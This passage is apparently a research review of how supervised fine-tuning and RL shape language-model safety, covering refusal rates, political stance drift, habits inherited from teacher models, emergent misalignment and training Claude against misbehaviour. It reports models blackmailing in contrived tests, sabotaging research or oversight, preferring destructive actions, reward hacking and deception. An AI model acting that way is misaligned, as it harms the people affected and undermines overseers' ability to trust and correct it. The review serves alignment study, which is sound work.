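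- On 50,000 anonymized user prompts from AI Studio, Google's site for developers, judging models looked for unwanted behavior in Gemini's reasoning and answers.

The SFT-only models scored close to the released ones throughout, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers don't extend this finding to other developers' models, and note that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. They also warn that many of the problems the judges reported in user prompts are probably false alarms. These would affect both versions alike and could make them look more similar than they are.

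The later stages added little in this comparison, but it has no scores for the pretrained models without SFT, so we can't tell how much SFT added. Readers pointed this out in comments on the update. They also suggested that the tests may not measure what RL changes, or that Google's RL does little for safety, in which case another developer's RL might do more.

OLMo 3, an open model with published copies from each stage, allows a similar comparison that includes the base model. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter versions harmful requests from two benchmarks. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Think version reasons at length first. The table shows the percentage of final answers that a judging model classified as unsafe.

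| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| After SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| After DPO and RL | 3.9 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Almost all of the improvement over the base model came by the end of SFT. The later stages changed the rates by a few points, though on AILuminate they doubled the Instruct model's rate. The Think model was less safe than the Instruct model at each stage. This fits the earlier finding that training on long reasoning weakens refusals, but the two models also had different training data.

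OLMo's developers also released models that went straight from pretraining to RL. The base model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 39.0%, compared with 10.3% after RL on instruction following, 35.1% after RL on mathematics and 55.7% after RL on general tasks. RL can therefore substantially raise or lower the unsafe rate. The rate probably changed less in the main versions because SFT had already taught them to refuse and later training didn't strongly discourage refusal.

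### Stances on political questions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed during training. They assembled 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

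The team ran SFT on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by a model. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The models took on these leanings early in training. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 points within the first tenth of the run. Training on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. The datasets' creators meant to teach models to follow instructions and did not intend to teach them political views.

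The researchers then trained the SFT models on two common sets of human and AI preferences. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version. With one of the datasets, SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points and PPO by 20, both more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration. Most other changes were 13 points or less. The researchers describe the changes as minimal, which is too strong for some topics.

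Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to a small "value gap" in common preference data, where the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, they had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then labeled one side as preferred. When they labeled the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO didn't change it. When they labeled the opposing answers as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition.

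On immigration, only the DPO result clearly supports the explanation. With the ordinary preference data, support had risen by 2 points with DPO, 18 with SimPO and 11 with PPO, so widening the gap did not increase the effect of SimPO or PPO. This comparison is rough because the runs may have started from different SFT models. The researchers attribute PPO's result to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. PPO is also the only one of the three methods that trains on the model's own answers. The study therefore supports a claim about common preference training more than a claim about RL in general.

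Preference training can also fail when the data show a clear contrast. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one, the training measurements were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 test requests. DPO had taught it to rank one given answer above another but had not changed the first word it produced when writing its own answers.

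### Who wrote the SFT answers?

SFT on an RL-trained model's rollouts can pass on what RL taught that model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless example. OpenAI's models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, mainly because of an RL reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned the creatures. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

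The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, although the Nerdy personality was never available for it. SFT may not be the only reason, because OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it had found the faulty reward. Still, someone testing GPT-5.5 straight after SFT would probably have found the habit and attributed it to SFT, even though it started with RL.

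The same caution applies to Gemini. A Google DeepMind follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced two of Gemini's unwanted habits to its teacher model: refusing to believe that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The researchers ran SFT on the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash with 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data and varied only which model wrote the answers. Both habits persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the researchers used OLMo's original answers, from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, or answers from two other Chinese models.

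A third habit, expressing distress when a user repeatedly says that an answer is wrong, depended more on the prompts than on the teacher. The experiment shows that an SFT-only model may resemble the finished one partly because a finished model wrote its training data, but it doesn't show how the teacher acquired any of these habits.

### Why deleting bad examples often fails

The follow-up found that deleting the SFT examples that show an unwanted habit is often a poor way to remove it. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The results for blackmail were similar with 540 prompts for which either answer involved role-play, apparently because Gemini treats the blackmail scenario as role-play.

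The difference makes sense because a replacement answer shows the model what to do in that situation, while a deletion leaves it to generalize from the rest of the data. The remaining Gemini answers may contain milder forms of the habit, or they may suggest a general character whose other traits the model then fills in, but the researchers could not tell which. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, was enough to make blackmail more common.

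A model can avoid blackmail by failing to notice the opportunity, which complicates the blackmail result. OLMo almost never noticed it. Gemini 3 Flash trained on OLMo's answers noticed it slightly less often than the other student models, but it was the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) offers some independent support. Student models were trained on the work of a teacher agent that preferred destructive actions, after a keyword filter had removed the visible cases. A second filter, using a language model, found only 1 more among 1,200 examples. The students' average rate of destructive behavior was 41.8% when the second filter was applied to their training data, compared with 35.5% when it was not. The rise is probably noise, since results varied widely between training runs, but the students clearly learned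 the preference from data that looked clean.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Both SFT and RL can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after SFT on code with deliberate security flaws, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice how to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

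The OpenAI team then got the same effect from RL. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers in four subjects, and the model's answers to unrelated questions became increasingly malicious. The grader supplied only a score, so the model had no malicious text to copy. The researchers infer that the model had already learned some representation of a malicious character in pretraining, and that either supervised fine-tuning or RL can bring it out.

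RL had a stronger effect on a version of o3-mini without safety training than on the safety-trained version, while safety training made little difference to how GPT-4o responded to SFT. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in RL because RL works on the model's own answers. If so, good behaviour learned at an earlier stage only partly protects a model against a bad reward, since the safety-trained o3-mini also became misaligned.

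These graders were designed to reward bad answers. In a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues studied models that learned to hack the reward on real coding tasks. They found no broad misalignment, but they did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to fully suppress the misalignment caused by SFT on insecure code.

### Imitation as an alignment stage

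Google DeepMind concludes that SFT is a good stage at which to intervene in Gemini's behavior. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists both Gemini studies under work that the company's safety team aims to bring into production. How well an SFT intervention works depends heavily on what the demonstrations contain.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. SFT on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant's answers also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

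A 3-million-token dataset in which Claude advises users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the 85-million-token one. The smaller dataset was also less like the test, so the result is better evidence of a general change. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%. They report similar effects from using the same prompts in RL with suitable rewards, which suggests that the content of the training matters more here than the choice between SFT and RL.

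De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found a similar benefit from stating reasons in a much simpler task. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics answers that put the result in a box. The model then boxed its answers to 10.3% of other questions. When each training answer began by stating the rule, the share rose to 94.5%. An irrelevant opening sentence also raised the share, to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why. Some of the benefit of adding reasons may therefore not come from the reasons themselves.

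It is less certain that behaviour learned by imitation survives later training. At Anthropic, the gains from better SFT and from training on documents about Claude's constitution persisted through RL, but that RL used tasks designed to make the model less harmful, so it had the same aim as the earlier training. De la Fuente and Conmy studied a Qwen3-32B model that had learned from Claude's answers to behave less selfishly. They found that SFT on unrelated, harmless data could erase the new behaviour without reducing the model's abilities. The behaviour lasted better when the original training also included the model's own answers to ordinary prompts.

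A good score after SFT is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in situations the demonstrations don't resemble. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios much like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but in situations unlike its training data it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods don't replace good RL, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its RL tasks reward cheating.
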